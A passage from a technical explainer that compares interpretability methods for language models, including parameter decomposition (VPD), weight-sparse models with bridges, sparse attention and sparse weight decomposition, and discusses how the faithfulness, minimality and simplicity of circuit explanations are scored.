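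The larger graph isn't complete either, since the adversary lowers the probability of "her" to 0.443, compared with 0.586 in the full model. The test was also fairly easy, as the attack used only four steps, the same number as in pruning. In the first two rows, both graphs give "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, because pruning rewards a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the full model's predictions.

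A second example shows more directly how plain masking can mislead. After `< u , v`, the full model predicts `>` with a probability of 0.547. The adversarially pruned graph has 158 subcomponents, including five in the output matrix of layer 1's attention at `v`. Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether these five matter:

- In the full model, ablating them lowers the probability of `>` to 0.015.
- In the pruned graph with adversarial masks, removing them lowers it to 0.021.
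- In the same graph with the importances as masks, removing them leaves it at about 1.000.

Plain masking would therefore make these subcomponents look unnecessary, although the full model depends on them. Drori found a similar problem with pruned circuits in weight-sparse models.

Ablating the layer 2 attention outputs lowers the probability of `>` to 0.02 and raises that of `)` from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer the right kind, so layer 2 seems to carry information about which bracket is open.

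Bushnaq and colleagues also used the graph to predict the model's behavior. None of the query subcomponents appeared to depend on the comma before `v`, so they reasoned that the model might close the bracket after `u` as well. The model's top prediction there was indeed `>`, although its probability was only 0.119.

### Editing emoticons by hand

If a subcomponent has a specific role, changing it should change the model in a specific way. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by trying to turn emoticons such as `:)` and `;)` into surprised faces, `:o`. Making "o" more likely after every colon would not work, because colons also appear in times, lists and code.

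They found six subcomponents in the output matrix of the layer 2 MLP that are active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly anywhere else. They edited one of them, keeping the direction it reads, $V$, and replacing the direction it writes, $U$. If $\hat u_o$ is the direction that raises the logit for "o", scaled to length 1, the new matrix is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - U V^\top - \alpha\,\hat u_o V^\top$$

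where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign before $\alpha$ is there because this subcomponent's inner activation is negative on emoticons. With $\alpha = 3$ and an inner activation of −2, the edited subcomponent adds 6 units in the direction of "o". On other text its inner activation is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing.

After the edit, the model tended to complete emoticons with "o", as intended. To measure side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues computed the KL divergence from the original model on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon character, and on text in general. They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a matrix. The LoRA training rewarded "o" in emoticons and penalised changes to the predictions around them.

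With 10 training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off near emoticons than the hand edit, but a worse one on general text. With 947 examples, it was better on both. Some of the hand edit's side effects may occur because layer 3 also reads what the edited subcomponent writes, so a different write direction might improve the edit.

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says the edit demonstrates that VPD identifies real computational machinery. The edit is good evidence that this one subcomponent reads a direction specific to emoticons. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they deliberately chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents, so the result is little evidence of how often such edits would work. The comparison with LoRA also understates one advantage of the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent's importance to find the training examples. Otherwise,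 they would have needed another way to tell emoticons from ordinary punctuation.

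## Adding sparse structure to models already trained

Weight-sparse models have few connections to trace, but training them takes a lot of compute, and their circuits explain only those models. VPD explains an ordinary model, but each of its subcomponents can read from and write to every channel. Researchers have tried three ways to get sparse connections from an existing dense model: training a sparse model to mirror the dense one, retraining the dense model's attention so that few tokens exchange information, and approximating its weight matrices with products of sparse ones. All three produce a model that differs from the original, so an explanation of the new model may not hold for the old one.

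### A sparse model coupled to a dense one

Gao and colleagues train a weight-sparse model alongside a dense model that is already trained. A bridge connects the two models' residual streams before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which applies a linear map to the dense activations and keeps only the largest values, and a decoder, which maps the sparse activations linearly back to dense ones. A bridge works like a sparse autoencoder whose features also have to serve as the residual stream of the weight-sparse model.

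Let $h^d_i$ and $h^s_i$ be the dense and sparse residual streams at location $i$, and let $f_i$ and $g_i$ be the encoder and decoder there. $D_i$ and $S_i$ stand for the rest of the dense and sparse models from that location on, and $y^d$ for the dense model's predictions. Training adds three losses to the sparse model's usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\bigl(f_i(h^d_i),\, h^s_i\bigr) + \mathrm{NMSE}\bigl(g_i(h^s_i),\, h^d_i\bigr)$$

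$$\mathcal{L}_{d\to s} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\bigl(y^d,\, S_i(f_i(h^d_i))\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{s\to d} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\bigl(y^d,\, D_i(g_i(h^s_i))\bigr)$$

NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$ trains the bridges to translate accurately. The other two losses use hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. Both losses train the output of these runs to match the dense model's predictions.

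Ideally, every mixture of sparse and dense layers would work. A four-layer model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are $2^8 = 256$ mixtures. The losses cover only the 16 runs that switch once between the sparse and dense models, at any of eight locations and in either direction.

### Steering the dense model through a bridge

Gao and colleagues tested whether changing one readable channel in the sparse model could tell them how to change the dense one. They pruned the sparse model on a task and chose a node that seemed important and easy to interpret. They then computed how the node's activation differs between two versions of a prompt, and used the bridge to convert this difference into a change to the dense model:

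$$\Delta = \alpha\,(x_{\text{other}} - x_{\text{actual}})\,r$$

Here $x_{\text{actual}}$ is the node's activation on the prompt, $x_{\text{other}}$ is its activation on the other version, and $r$ is the bridge's vector for that channel, rescaled because the two residual streams differ in size. The strength $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference). For example, if the channel is 3 after the prompt's double quote and −3 after the other version's single quote, a strength of 0.5 adds $-3r$ to the dense model's activations at that token.

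In the first experiment, both models had four layers and the task was to close a string. The chosen channel distinguishes double from single quotes at the input to the last attention layer. When Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a double-quoted string and steered it towards the single-quote value, its probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

In the second, the dense model had to follow `while True` with a colon and `return True` with a new line. The channel comes from another sparse model bridged to the same dense model, and it is strongly negative on lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`. Steering it on a prompt that ended in `return True` made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first. The dense model may store this information in several places, or the bridge may translate this channel less well.

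These experiments show that the bridge can find directions that matter in the dense model. They are weaker evidence that the two models share a circuit. The losses compare the layers' outputs, and a dense layer and a sparse one could compute matching outputs in different ways. Finding steering directions also doesn't require a sparse model, since one can often get them by subtracting a dense model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average on another.

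The choice of node is another source of error. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* found nodes that change meaning when the rest of the model is pruned, so a node's label should come from the full sparse model. The study's code can train bridges, but Drori reports no results from them.

Bridges also don't avoid the compute needed for sparse training. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing it by training a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving deception or refusal. When they released the work in 2025, they named extracting circuits from dense models as one of two ways forward, and in their 2026 ICML abstract they still call the results preliminary.

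### Fewer links between tokens

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrain the dense model itself. Their method makes attention sparse but leaves the weights dense. They use "edge" to mean a link between two tokens in one attention head, whereas Gao and colleagues use it to mean a nonzero weight.

In ordinary attention, softmax gives every earlier token a share above zero, so a little information flows along every edge. Draye and colleagues add a gate $A_{ij}$ to each edge, which is either 0 or 1. If $p_{ij}$ is the usual share and $v_j$ the value at position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ becomes

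$$\sum_{j} A_{ij}\,p_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \Pr(A_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is a sigmoid and $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key. A query and key with a product of 2 open the gate 88% of the time, while a product of −6 opens it about 0.2% of the time. Because the gates use the existing queries and keys, training can start from the original weights.

Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the cross-entropy loss stays at or below a target $\tau$:

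$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\;\min_{\theta}\;\Bigl[\sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| + \lambda\,(\mathrm{CE} - \tau)\Bigr]$$

$|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. When the loss is above the target, $\lambda$ grows and training concentrates on prediction. When the loss is below it, $\lambda$ shrinks and more gates close. An additional loss keeps the predictions close to the original model's.

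Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion. They fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights but used LoRA for OLMo. Each run took about two weeks, on one H100 GPU for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Open edges | Training context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% | 64 tokens |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% | 512 tokens |

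Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, so sparsity slightly reduced their accuracy. The sequences were short, especially for GPT-2, which can process up to 1,024 tokens. Longer texts might need more long-range links.

### How circuits became up to 100 times smaller

Draye and colleagues measured circuit size using activation patching on pairs of prompts with different right answers. They ranked components by how much patching each one changed the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. They then counted how many of the highest-ranked components they had to keep to preserve 90% of the gap.

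Across the tasks for the two models, the retrained versions needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges than the originals. The often-quoted figure of 100 rounds up the top of this range. The retrained versions needed only 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads. Some reduction in edges is expected, because a closed gate can't contribute to any circuit.

Draye and colleagues tried both zero and mean ablation for each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuits. This treats both models alike, but Drori's experiments showed that a smaller circuit isn't necessarily more faithful. Circuit size also depends on how heads are ranked. When Draye and colleagues ranked them by average importance over a whole task instead of on each prompt, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original to complete a date range with a later year. They suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits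 for different examples of the task.

Sparse attention also made it easier to trace influence between transcoder features. For each link between two features in GPT-2, the researchers measured which pairs of tokens carried it. In the sparse model, 16.1 times fewer pairs accounted for 90% of the total, and computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

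A circuit found this way describes the retrained model. That model has similar loss and benchmark scores to the original, but this doesn't establish that the two work the same way, and the retraining is meant to change how the model routes information. This matters less if a developer deploys the sparse version. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

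### Two sparse matrices in place of one

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, make the weights themselves sparse. Sparse weight decomposition (SWD) approximates a dense matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices. With an input $h$ written as a row of numbers, the objective is

$$\min_{A,B}\;\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert A \rVert_0 + \lVert B \rVert_0 \le K$$

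where $K$ limits the total number of nonzero entries in the two matrices. The average is over activations from a sample of text, so errors count more in directions the model often uses. An error of 0.1 in a weight changes the output by 1 if the input is typically 10, but by only 0.01 if it is typically 0.1.

Finding the best pair of matrices exactly is infeasible. Yan and colleagues use Double Sparse Factorization, an approximate method developed for compressing networks, which holds one matrix fixed while it improves the other and then swaps them. Each improvement repeats three operations:

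1. Fit the matrix by least squares, as if all its entries could be nonzero.
2. Keep the largest entries up to the limit and set the rest to zero.
3. Record the gap between the two versions, so that the next fit takes it into account.

At the end, the method fixes the positions of the nonzero entries and refits the values in one matrix.

A unit consists of column $i$ of $A$ and row $i$ of $B$. It reads one number from the input and writes a multiple of one vector to the output:

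$$z_i = h\,A_{:,i}, \qquad hAB = \sum_i z_i\,B_{i,:}$$

Each unit is a rank-one matrix, like a VPD subcomponent, but its reading and writing vectors are sparse. Unlike VPD, SWD has no causal importances, so its objective does not penalize needing many units on each input. Researchers choose units for a circuit afterwards by estimating how much each one contributes to the right answer on a task.

### Results on single matrices

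Yan and colleagues first replaced the output matrix of one MLP in GPT-2 small. It has 3,072 × 768 entries, which SWD splits into 768 units. They compared SWD with transcoders that replaced the same matrix and with a variant of VPD:

| Replacement | Tokens used | Rise in loss | Average edges per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWD, half as many nonzero entries as $W$ | 16,384 | 0.0009 | about 1,536 |
| SWD, a quarter as many | 16,384 | 0.0083 | about 768 |
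| Transcoder, 3,072 features | 2.05 million | 0.0005 | 3,840 |
| Transcoder, 12,288 features | 2.05 million | 0.0010 | 3,840 |
| VPD variant | 4.19 million | 0.0009 | 3,840 |

SWD reached a similar loss with less than 1% of the data. A version that approximates the weights without using any text also produced usable units, but its loss was higher when the matrices were very sparse.

The researchers then extracted circuits for four tasks, such as predicting a pronoun or the name of an argument in a function's documentation. On all four, at matched loss, SWD needed fewer edges than the other methods to reach the same sufficiency and necessity. The pattern held on one MLP matrix in each of three Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) and in Qwen3.5-27B.

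The largest test covers a single matrix in layer 31, so it provides little evidence about how the method would scale to a whole model of that size. The methods' losses were also less closely matched in this test. The VPD variant's loss was 0.0023 above SWD's, outside the permitted gap of 0.001, and one transcoder was slightly over the limit. SWD's replacement had a slightly lower loss than the original model. One matrix has so little effect on a model of this size that the model's average loss is a weak check on whether the replacement does the same computation.

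These circuits are also easier to find than circuits in a whole model, because everything outside the chosen matrix keeps working. With the text-free version, three units preserved 96% of the score on the documentation task, probably because most of the computation for that task happens elsewhere in the model.

### What counting edges favours

Counting edges favors SWD by construction. In the GPT-2 matrix, a unit with dense vectors has 3,072 reading weights and 768 writing weights, or 3,840 edges. An average SWD unit has 1,536 edges at the matched setting, so a circuit of dense units would have 2.5 times as many edges as an SWD circuit with the same number of units.

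One reported result helps separate the effect of using fewer units from the effect of using fewer edges per unit. On the date-range task, with zero ablation, SWD needed 12,303 edges to preserve the full score and the smaller transcoder needed 184,320, which is 15 times as many. The transcoder's total corresponds to exactly 48 features, and SWD's to about 16 units with an average number of edges. Fewer units therefore account for a factor of about three, and fewer edges per unit for a factor of about five. This comparison uses the sparser version of SWD, whose rise in loss was about 16 times the transcoder's.

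As a control, Yan and colleagues compared SWD with two exact factorisations of the same matrix, a singular value decomposition and a random rotation. Both have dense vectors and needed more edges than SWD. SWD's advantage was smaller and less consistent when the researchers counted units instead. The dense factorisations were competitive on the indirect-object task and in part of the documentation task, but SWD needed fewer units in most other cases.

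Transcoders normally replace a whole MLP, including its nonlinear function. In a test of this kind on GPT-2, SWD often needed fewer edges than the transcoder to reach the same necessity, but the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons of sufficiency and number of units.

These tests support few conclusions about VPD itself. Standard VPD never matched the other methods' loss, even after 1.6 billion tokens on GPT-2, so Yan and colleagues left it out of the circuit comparison. They instead used a variant that learns to reproduce one matrix's output, with the importances as masks. They don't describe using random or adversarial masks with it, although those are VPD's main protection against false decompositions.

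It's also unclear how much easier the remaining edges are to interpret. In a weight-sparse model, training encourages individual channels to represent recognisable concepts. SWD's edges lead to the channels and neurons of the original dense model, most of which have no simple meaning. It's hard to interpret a unit with 1,536 such edges by following them one at a time.

### Replacing every matrix in GPT-2 small

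Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once is a harder test, because the errors add up. The sparse factors have 26.8 million nonzero entries, about 32% as many as the original matrices. With these factors, the model's loss was 3.90. Yan and colleagues then lowered the loss to 3.44 by fine-tuning the nonzero values without changing their positions.

They compared this with a model of the same size that they trained from scratch using a form of the weight-sparse recipe. That model had almost the same number of nonzero weights and reached a loss of 3.45 after 2.88 billion tokens. SWD used 20.6 million tokens, including fine-tuning, or about 0.7% as many. This count excludes the text used to train GPT-2, so it covers only adding sparsity to an existing model.

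Yan and colleagues plot the original GPT-2's loss as a line on a graph but don't state its value, so it is hard to say how much capability the replacement lost. Draye and colleagues report a loss of 3.48 for GPT-2, but they used different text and much shorter sequences, so that number can't be used for the comparison.

The sparse model is also poorly representative of the ones Gao and colleagues trained. Yan and colleagues evaluated it 58% of the way through its planned training, when its learning rate was still well above zero and 32% of its weights were nonzero, compared with about 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also left out the activation sparsity that had helped in the original work.

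The two models' circuits were broadly comparable on two tasks but differed on the indirect-object and documentation tasks. On those, removing SWD's circuits hurt its performance, while removing the sparse model's circuits had little effect. The sparse model's circuits could include only MLP neurons, but both tasks depend on moving information between tokens. Leaving out its attention channels may explain much of the difference.

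### What individual units respond to

Yan and colleagues looked at six units that ranked highly on the date-range task. A language model labelled them from the passages that activated them most, and four of the labels concerned numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits the task. But the passages came from a sample of only 2,048 tokens, and many of the published examples are about lobsters, so a wider sample might well change some of the labels.

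They also used one unit's reading direction to edit GPT-2 on the prompt "The opposite of up is". The strongest edit increased the gap between the logits of "down" and "left" by 0.216, from 3.26, and had very little effect on seven unrelated prompts. LoRA produced larger changes but had more side effects.

Removing one query unit in an attention head shifted most of the attention to the first token. This was the clearest response in a search over 2,160 combinations of prompts, heads and pairs of units, so it is an example of what a unit can do and may not be typical.

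The units may not be unique either. Yan and colleagues note they can depend on the calibration text, the starting point and the number of nonzero entries allowed. The factors can also reproduce the original weights inaccurately. With a quarter as many nonzero entries, the error in the GPT-2 matrix was 36.6% of the matrix's size when the method approximated the weights directly, so most of the error comes from the limit on nonzero entries. The error rose to 41.5% when the method used calibration text, because it then prioritizes accuracy on the inputs in that text. Matching the average loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the replacement will behave like the original on unusual text.

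## How faithfulness, minimality and simplicity are scored

Researchers sometimes call a replacement faithful if it matches the original model's average loss, and sometimes set stricter requirements. Minimality and simplicity also have several meanings. The table shows what each term means in the two main approaches.

| | Weight-sparse model | Parameter decomposition (VPD) |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | The sparse model itself | An ordinary model that already exists |
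| What can be unfaithful | A circuit extracted for one task | The subcomponents and their importances |
| Faithfulness | Task loss when all nodes outside the circuit stay at their averages | Distance from the original weights, and KL divergence from the original predictions under random and adversarial masks |
| Minimality | Edges per task | Subcomponents needed per position |
| Simplicity | Follows from the zero weights | Rank-one pieces, plus a penalty on frequent use |

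### What an explanation has to match

A weight-sparse model doesn't have to match another model, because it is the model that researchers want to understand. Only a circuit that someone extracts from it can be unfaithful. (This changes if researchers use a bridge to explain a dense model, since the sparse model then has to match the dense one.)

A decomposition has to match the original model in both its weights and its behaviour. Braun and colleagues point out that matching the weights is the stricter requirement. Pieces that add up to the original weights must give the original behaviour when they all run together, but different weights can also produce that behaviour. Matching the weights is still easy, because adding a piece that contains whatever the others leave out makes any set add up. A harder test is how the model behaves when some of the pieces are removed.

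VPD compares the masked model's predictions with the original model's, whereas pruning compares a circuit's predictions with the right answer. A circuit can therefore meet pruning's target loss even if it is more accurate than the model it is supposed to explain. For example, if the full model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and the wrong one 30%, a circuit that gives the right answer 86% meets the usual target of 0.15 nats, but its KL divergence from the full model is about 0.08 nats.

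### Edges per task and subcomponents per position

A circuit in a weight-sparse model has the same nodes for every prompt in its task, so its size is one number per task. VPD selects subcomponents separately at each position of each text, and its score is the average number selected per position.

The two can be compared by counting the numbers in each explanation. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a subcomponent's two vectors have 768 + 768 = 1,536 entries for an attention matrix and 3,072 + 768 = 3,840 for an MLP matrix. The 205 subcomponents needed at an average position contain between 315,000 and 790,000 numbers, depending on how many come from each kind of matrix. That is about 1–3% of the 28 million weights that VPD decomposed. The string-closing circuit has nine edges, each a single number.

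VPD's total is at least 35,000 times larger, but this doesn't make VPD the worse method. Its subcomponents have to reproduce a whole prediction over 50,277 tokens and the information used at later positions, while the nine edges only have to account for the choice between two ways of closing a string. The models also differ in size and training text, and the two explanations allow different amounts of error.

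The gap mostly disappears if one counts all the weights that a weight-sparse model uses at one position. The models in the main comparisons have between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero parameters, and about a quarter of the activations that feed into these parameters are nonzero, so roughly 225,000 to 3.7 million weights are in use at each position. The comparison still isn't quite fair, because VPD leaves out subcomponents that are active but don't affect the output.

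One can also narrow VPD's task to a single choice. The pruned graph for "her" in "The princess lost her crown" has 150 subcomponents, or between 230,000 and 576,000 numbers, which is still far more than nine. When Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the same graph without random or adversarial masks, only six subcomponents were left, with between 9,000 and 23,000 numbers. The stricter test thus left 25 times as many subcomponents. A minimality score therefore means little unless the reader knows which faithfulness test was used, and the string-closing circuit passed a much more lenient test than the graph with 150 subcomponents.

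The two methods also treat constant signals differently. Mean ablation keeps the average value of every node it removes, so a circuit can rely on constants that don't count towards its size. VPD removes a subcomponent by multiplying it by zero, which also removes any constant signal. For example, one attention output subcomponent in the model's layer 3 seems to act mainly as a bias that keeps activations at their usual size. Ablating it essentially destroys the prediction of `>` after `< u , v`, while ablating all the other layer 3 attention outputs in the graph only lowers the probability from 0.547 to 0.498. VPD therefore has to count this subcomponent as needed, but a circuit found with mean ablation might well have left it out.

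Multiplying a rank-one subcomponent by zero has the same effect as setting its inner activation to zero. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues therefore uses the same baseline as zero ablation, although they say that working with parameters avoids the need to choose a baseline for ablated activations.

Even comparisons on a single model depend on the unit. To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues counted active units in three ways:

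- **Per module.** This counts active features for a transcoder and active subcomponents per weight matrix for VPD.
- **Per reconstructed MLP output.** This adjusts for the two matrices that VPD uses in each MLP, and for cross-layer transcoder features that write to several layers.
- **Total active parameters.** This adjusts for the different number of parameters in each unit.

### Two meanings of simplicity

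In a weight-sparse model, each edge multiplies one number by one weight, so its simplicity doesn't need to be measured. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the big advantage of this approach is being certain that interactions are sparse and include no interference weights. The sparsity follows directly from the zero weights, but the absence of interference is less certain, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a weight in a sparse model that helps around the word "as" but appears to do some harm elsewhere.

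Parameter decomposition measures simplicity mainly by rank, which Bushnaq and colleagues limit to one for each piece. Measuring by rank can give the opposite answer from counting edges (nonzero weights). The 768 × 768 identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged, has only 768 edges, but its rank is 768. A single subcomponent with dense vectors has rank one but fills all 589,824 entries of the matrix, so it is simpler than the identity by rank and more complex by number of edges.

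Neither count measures how hard it is to describe what a piece represents. An edge may connect two nodes that each have several meanings, and a rank-one piece may read a direction that nobody can interpret. Some researchers don't use simplicity as a criterion. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), for example, tests how well a circuit preserves a behaviour, how localised the behaviour is, and whether the circuit is minimal.

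### Four tests, from lenient to strict

There are four main ways to test whether an explanation is faithful:

1. **Joint ablation** removes everything outside the explanation at once. Pruning in weight-sparse models works this way, with averages in place of the removed nodes.
2. **Random partial ablation** removes random amounts of each unneeded piece, as in SPD.
3. **Adversarial ablation** searches for the most damaging combination of removals, as in VPD.
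4. **Causal scrubbing** replaces activations with values from other inputs, both outside the explanation and within it.

Joint ablation tests only one combination of removals. At an average position, about 9,767 of VPD's living subcomponents are unneeded, so there are $2^{9767}$ ways to choose which of them to remove completely. Random masks sample from these combinations and from partial removals, and an adversary searches for the worst ones.

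A stricter test can expose more kinds of false explanation, but it doesn't always give a worse score. For example, VPD's loss is lower with random masks than with all the unneeded subcomponents removed.

Causal scrubbing is stricter than the other tests in that it also tests the labels an explanation gives to its parts. The others only test whether the parts outside the explanation are unimportant, so a VPD graph that passes the adversarial test would still pass if every subcomponent in it were labeled wrongly. But causal scrubbing draws its replacement values at random, so an explanation could pass it and still fail when an adversary chooses the values.

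### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a set of predictions about which activations can change without affecting behaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used the method to study how a small language model performs induction and how another model checks whether brackets are balanced. Gao and colleagues describe two conditions that an explanation has to meet:

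- **Equivalent values are interchangeable.** If two values of a node have the same meaning according to the explanation, swapping them shouldn't affect performance.
- **Irrelevant nodes can take any normal value.** If a node doesn't matter, replacing its activation with one from random training text shouldn't affect performance.

In the string-closing circuit, one channel is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote. Under the first condition, the channel's value at a double quote in one program should work equally well in any other program with a double quote. If the exact size of the value mattered, the explanation would be incomplete. The second condition applies to every node outside the circuit.

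Mean ablation is a weaker version of the second condition because it tests only one value per node. Suppose the circuit writes +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, and a discarded node adds +5 or −5 to the same channel. The node's average is 0, so mean ablation removes its effect and the circuit answers correctly. If the node instead takes values from random text, it determines the sign of the total, and the circuit is right only half the time. In the full model, another node might cancel this signal, in which case an explanation that leaves out both nodes omits part of how the model gets the answer.

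Gao and colleagues' circuits don't fully meet either condition. One way to test the first is to restrict each node to two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. The second was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation criterion.

They still think mean ablation loses relatively little. It may push a model into unusual states, but they argue that this should hurt performance far more often than it helps, so the method is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. They also checked that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, which makes it less likely that the circuit leaves out variation the model depends on.

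The argument about unusual states is convincing for a circuit chosen in advance, but pruning searches many possible circuits and keeps one that performs well. Even if most unusual states hurt performance, the search can find one that improves it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, pruning found small circuits that followed a nonsense rule. That study used zero ablation, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs with mean ablation.

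Gao and colleagues conclude that full confidence in their circuits ultimately requires some form of causal scrubbing. An explanation can look plausible without describing what the model computes, and they argue that interpretability can't support a safety guarantee without a way to detect such explanations.

However, a very detailed explanation can pass causal scrubbing without explaining anything. If every node matters and no two values are equivalent, the explanation permits no replacements, so it passes automatically. A pass means more when the explanation permits many replacements.

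### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition doesn't have to withstand every possible mask. In theoretical models of superposition, a network can contain more circuits than neurons. Each inactive circuit adds a little noise to the output, but these contributions mostly cancel.

Suppose there are 10,000 inactive circuits, each of which adds either +0.001 or −0.001 at random. Their total is typically around 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. An adversary that removes all the negative contributions leaves about 5,000 positive ones, which total about 5. If the decomposition had to withstand this attack, it would have to count most of the 10,000 circuits as needed, even though the network would give nearly the same output without any of them. In this example, the adversary's advantage grows with the size of the network. With a million inactive circuits, the typical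 total would be about 1, and the adversary could raise it to about 500.

This is a good argument against an adversary that can choose different masks for every text, and it is why the evaluation attack has to use the same masks for a whole batch. Masks that exploit the noise in one text should do little extra damage on others, whereas a real flaw would show up on many texts.

But VPD fails this restricted test too. The longest attack reached an average KL divergence of 40 nats. If all the damage were in one of the 128 texts, the divergence there would have to average more than 5,000 nats, which is implausible. The masks must therefore damage many texts, as one would expect from a real flaw. The adversary could still have fitted its masks to these texts, since it can adjust tens of thousands of values. Applying the same masks to new texts would help show whether it did. Until that is done,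 noise is a good reason not to require complete robustness, but it is a weak explanation for VPD's actual results.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't have a full answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations someone would want to perform and on which texts. For example, someone might remove the subcomponents that a model needs for biology but not for other subjects. This ablation is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text, and if it did, the model would behave unexpectedly only on that text.

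That seems reasonable when a person chooses the ablation by subject, but less so when an optimiser chooses it, because an optimiser can find rare combinations that a person would never try. A decomposition could therefore be robust enough for simple edits but not for automated pruning.

They also concede that the inactive circuits are slightly involved in the computation, so a description that leaves them out is only mostly faithful. They think the shorter description is usually worth the small loss of faithfulness. On this view, a faithfulness score should always come with the range of masks and texts it covers.

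### Description length as a common measure

Since edges and subcomponents are such different units, one could instead compare how many bits it takes to write down each explanation. Braun and colleagues based their method on this idea, called minimum description length, and Bushnaq and colleagues use it to group subcomponents.

The number of bits needed to describe the subcomponents used at a position depends on whether the reader already has a list of them. If the reader has the complete list of VPD's 9,972 living subcomponents, identifying one takes about 13.3 bits, so identifying the 205 needed at a position takes about 2,700 bits. A reader without the list also needs the numbers that make up those 205 subcomponents, which take between 2.5 million and 6.3 million bits at 8 bits per number. VPD's grouping method takes both cases into account.

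The list contains between 15 million and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. So although VPD shortens the description of each prediction, it may not shorten the description of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues leave the list out of their formula because it only has to be given once, which makes its length negligible over a large enough dataset, but it is still long for a person who has to learn what 10,000 subcomponents do.

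Thirty bits are enough to locate one weight among a billion, and another 8 bits can give its value, so the nine edges of the string-closing circuit take about 340 bits. A fair total would also include any constants the circuit needs from the averages of the other nodes. That total would still cover only one narrow task, so comparing it with VPD would require explaining the same behaviour in both models, with the same tolerance for error.

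Combining errors and explanation length in one score requires choosing how much accuracy is worth relative to length, and the ranking of two methods could depend on that choice. For example, using only VPD's needed subcomponents raises the loss by about 0.23 nats, or 0.33 bits, per token. Simply adding these bits to the length of the explanation would make an empty explanation score best, because leaving out all 205 subcomponents would shorten it by about 2,700 bits, while naming the next token directly takes fewer than 16.

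Bushnaq and colleagues also leave open what the description should be about. A sparse autoencoder gives a short description of a model's activations, and VPD gives one of the parameters the model needs. Researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, including the nonlinear steps, and neither method optimises for that directly.

An MLP's computation could become complicated much faster than the description of its parameters gets longer. If one subcomponent feeds the MLP's neurons, their activations depend on a single number, the subcomponent's inner activation, and measuring them at 10 values of that number could give a rough picture of what they do. With eight subcomponents, the description is only eight times as long, but the activations depend on eight numbers, and a grid with 10 values of each has 100 million points. The computation may be simpler than this in practice,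 because many subcomponents seem to interact little.

The attribution graphs don't fill this gap, because nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone.

### Predicting the model on new inputs

None of these scores measures whether a person can use an explanation to predict what the model will do on a new input. Even if a circuit has few edges and passes causal scrubbing, a reader might not be able to predict its answer to an unfamiliar prompt. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size doesn't fully capture what people mean by interpretability, and suggest that a better score could try to measure human understanding.

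Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights on new text comes closest to such a score, but their rules predict where a weight matters, not what the model will output.

Other evidence comes from individual examples. Bushnaq and colleagues correctly guessed from a graph that their model might also predict `>` after `u` in `< u , v`. The model did not predict a closing bracket directly after the comma. They suggest that it recognises an unfinished expression, but this is an interpretation of the result, not something they predicted from the graph.

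A proper test would use inputs chosen by someone else and compare how well people predict the model's behaviour when they have the explanation and when they have only seen examples. The bracket-counting circuit suggests that the difference could be large. Gao and colleagues used it to predict that the model would fail on long nested lists, but someone who had only seen the model close short lists correctly would probably have expected it to succeed.

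## Whether either approach can reach frontier language models

So far, researchers have applied these methods to whole models only at a small scale. In larger models, they have tested the methods on one matrix at a time. The table includes activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), Cao and colleagues' proposed alternative to VPD.

| Method | Whole models | Single matrices in larger models |
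|---|---|---|
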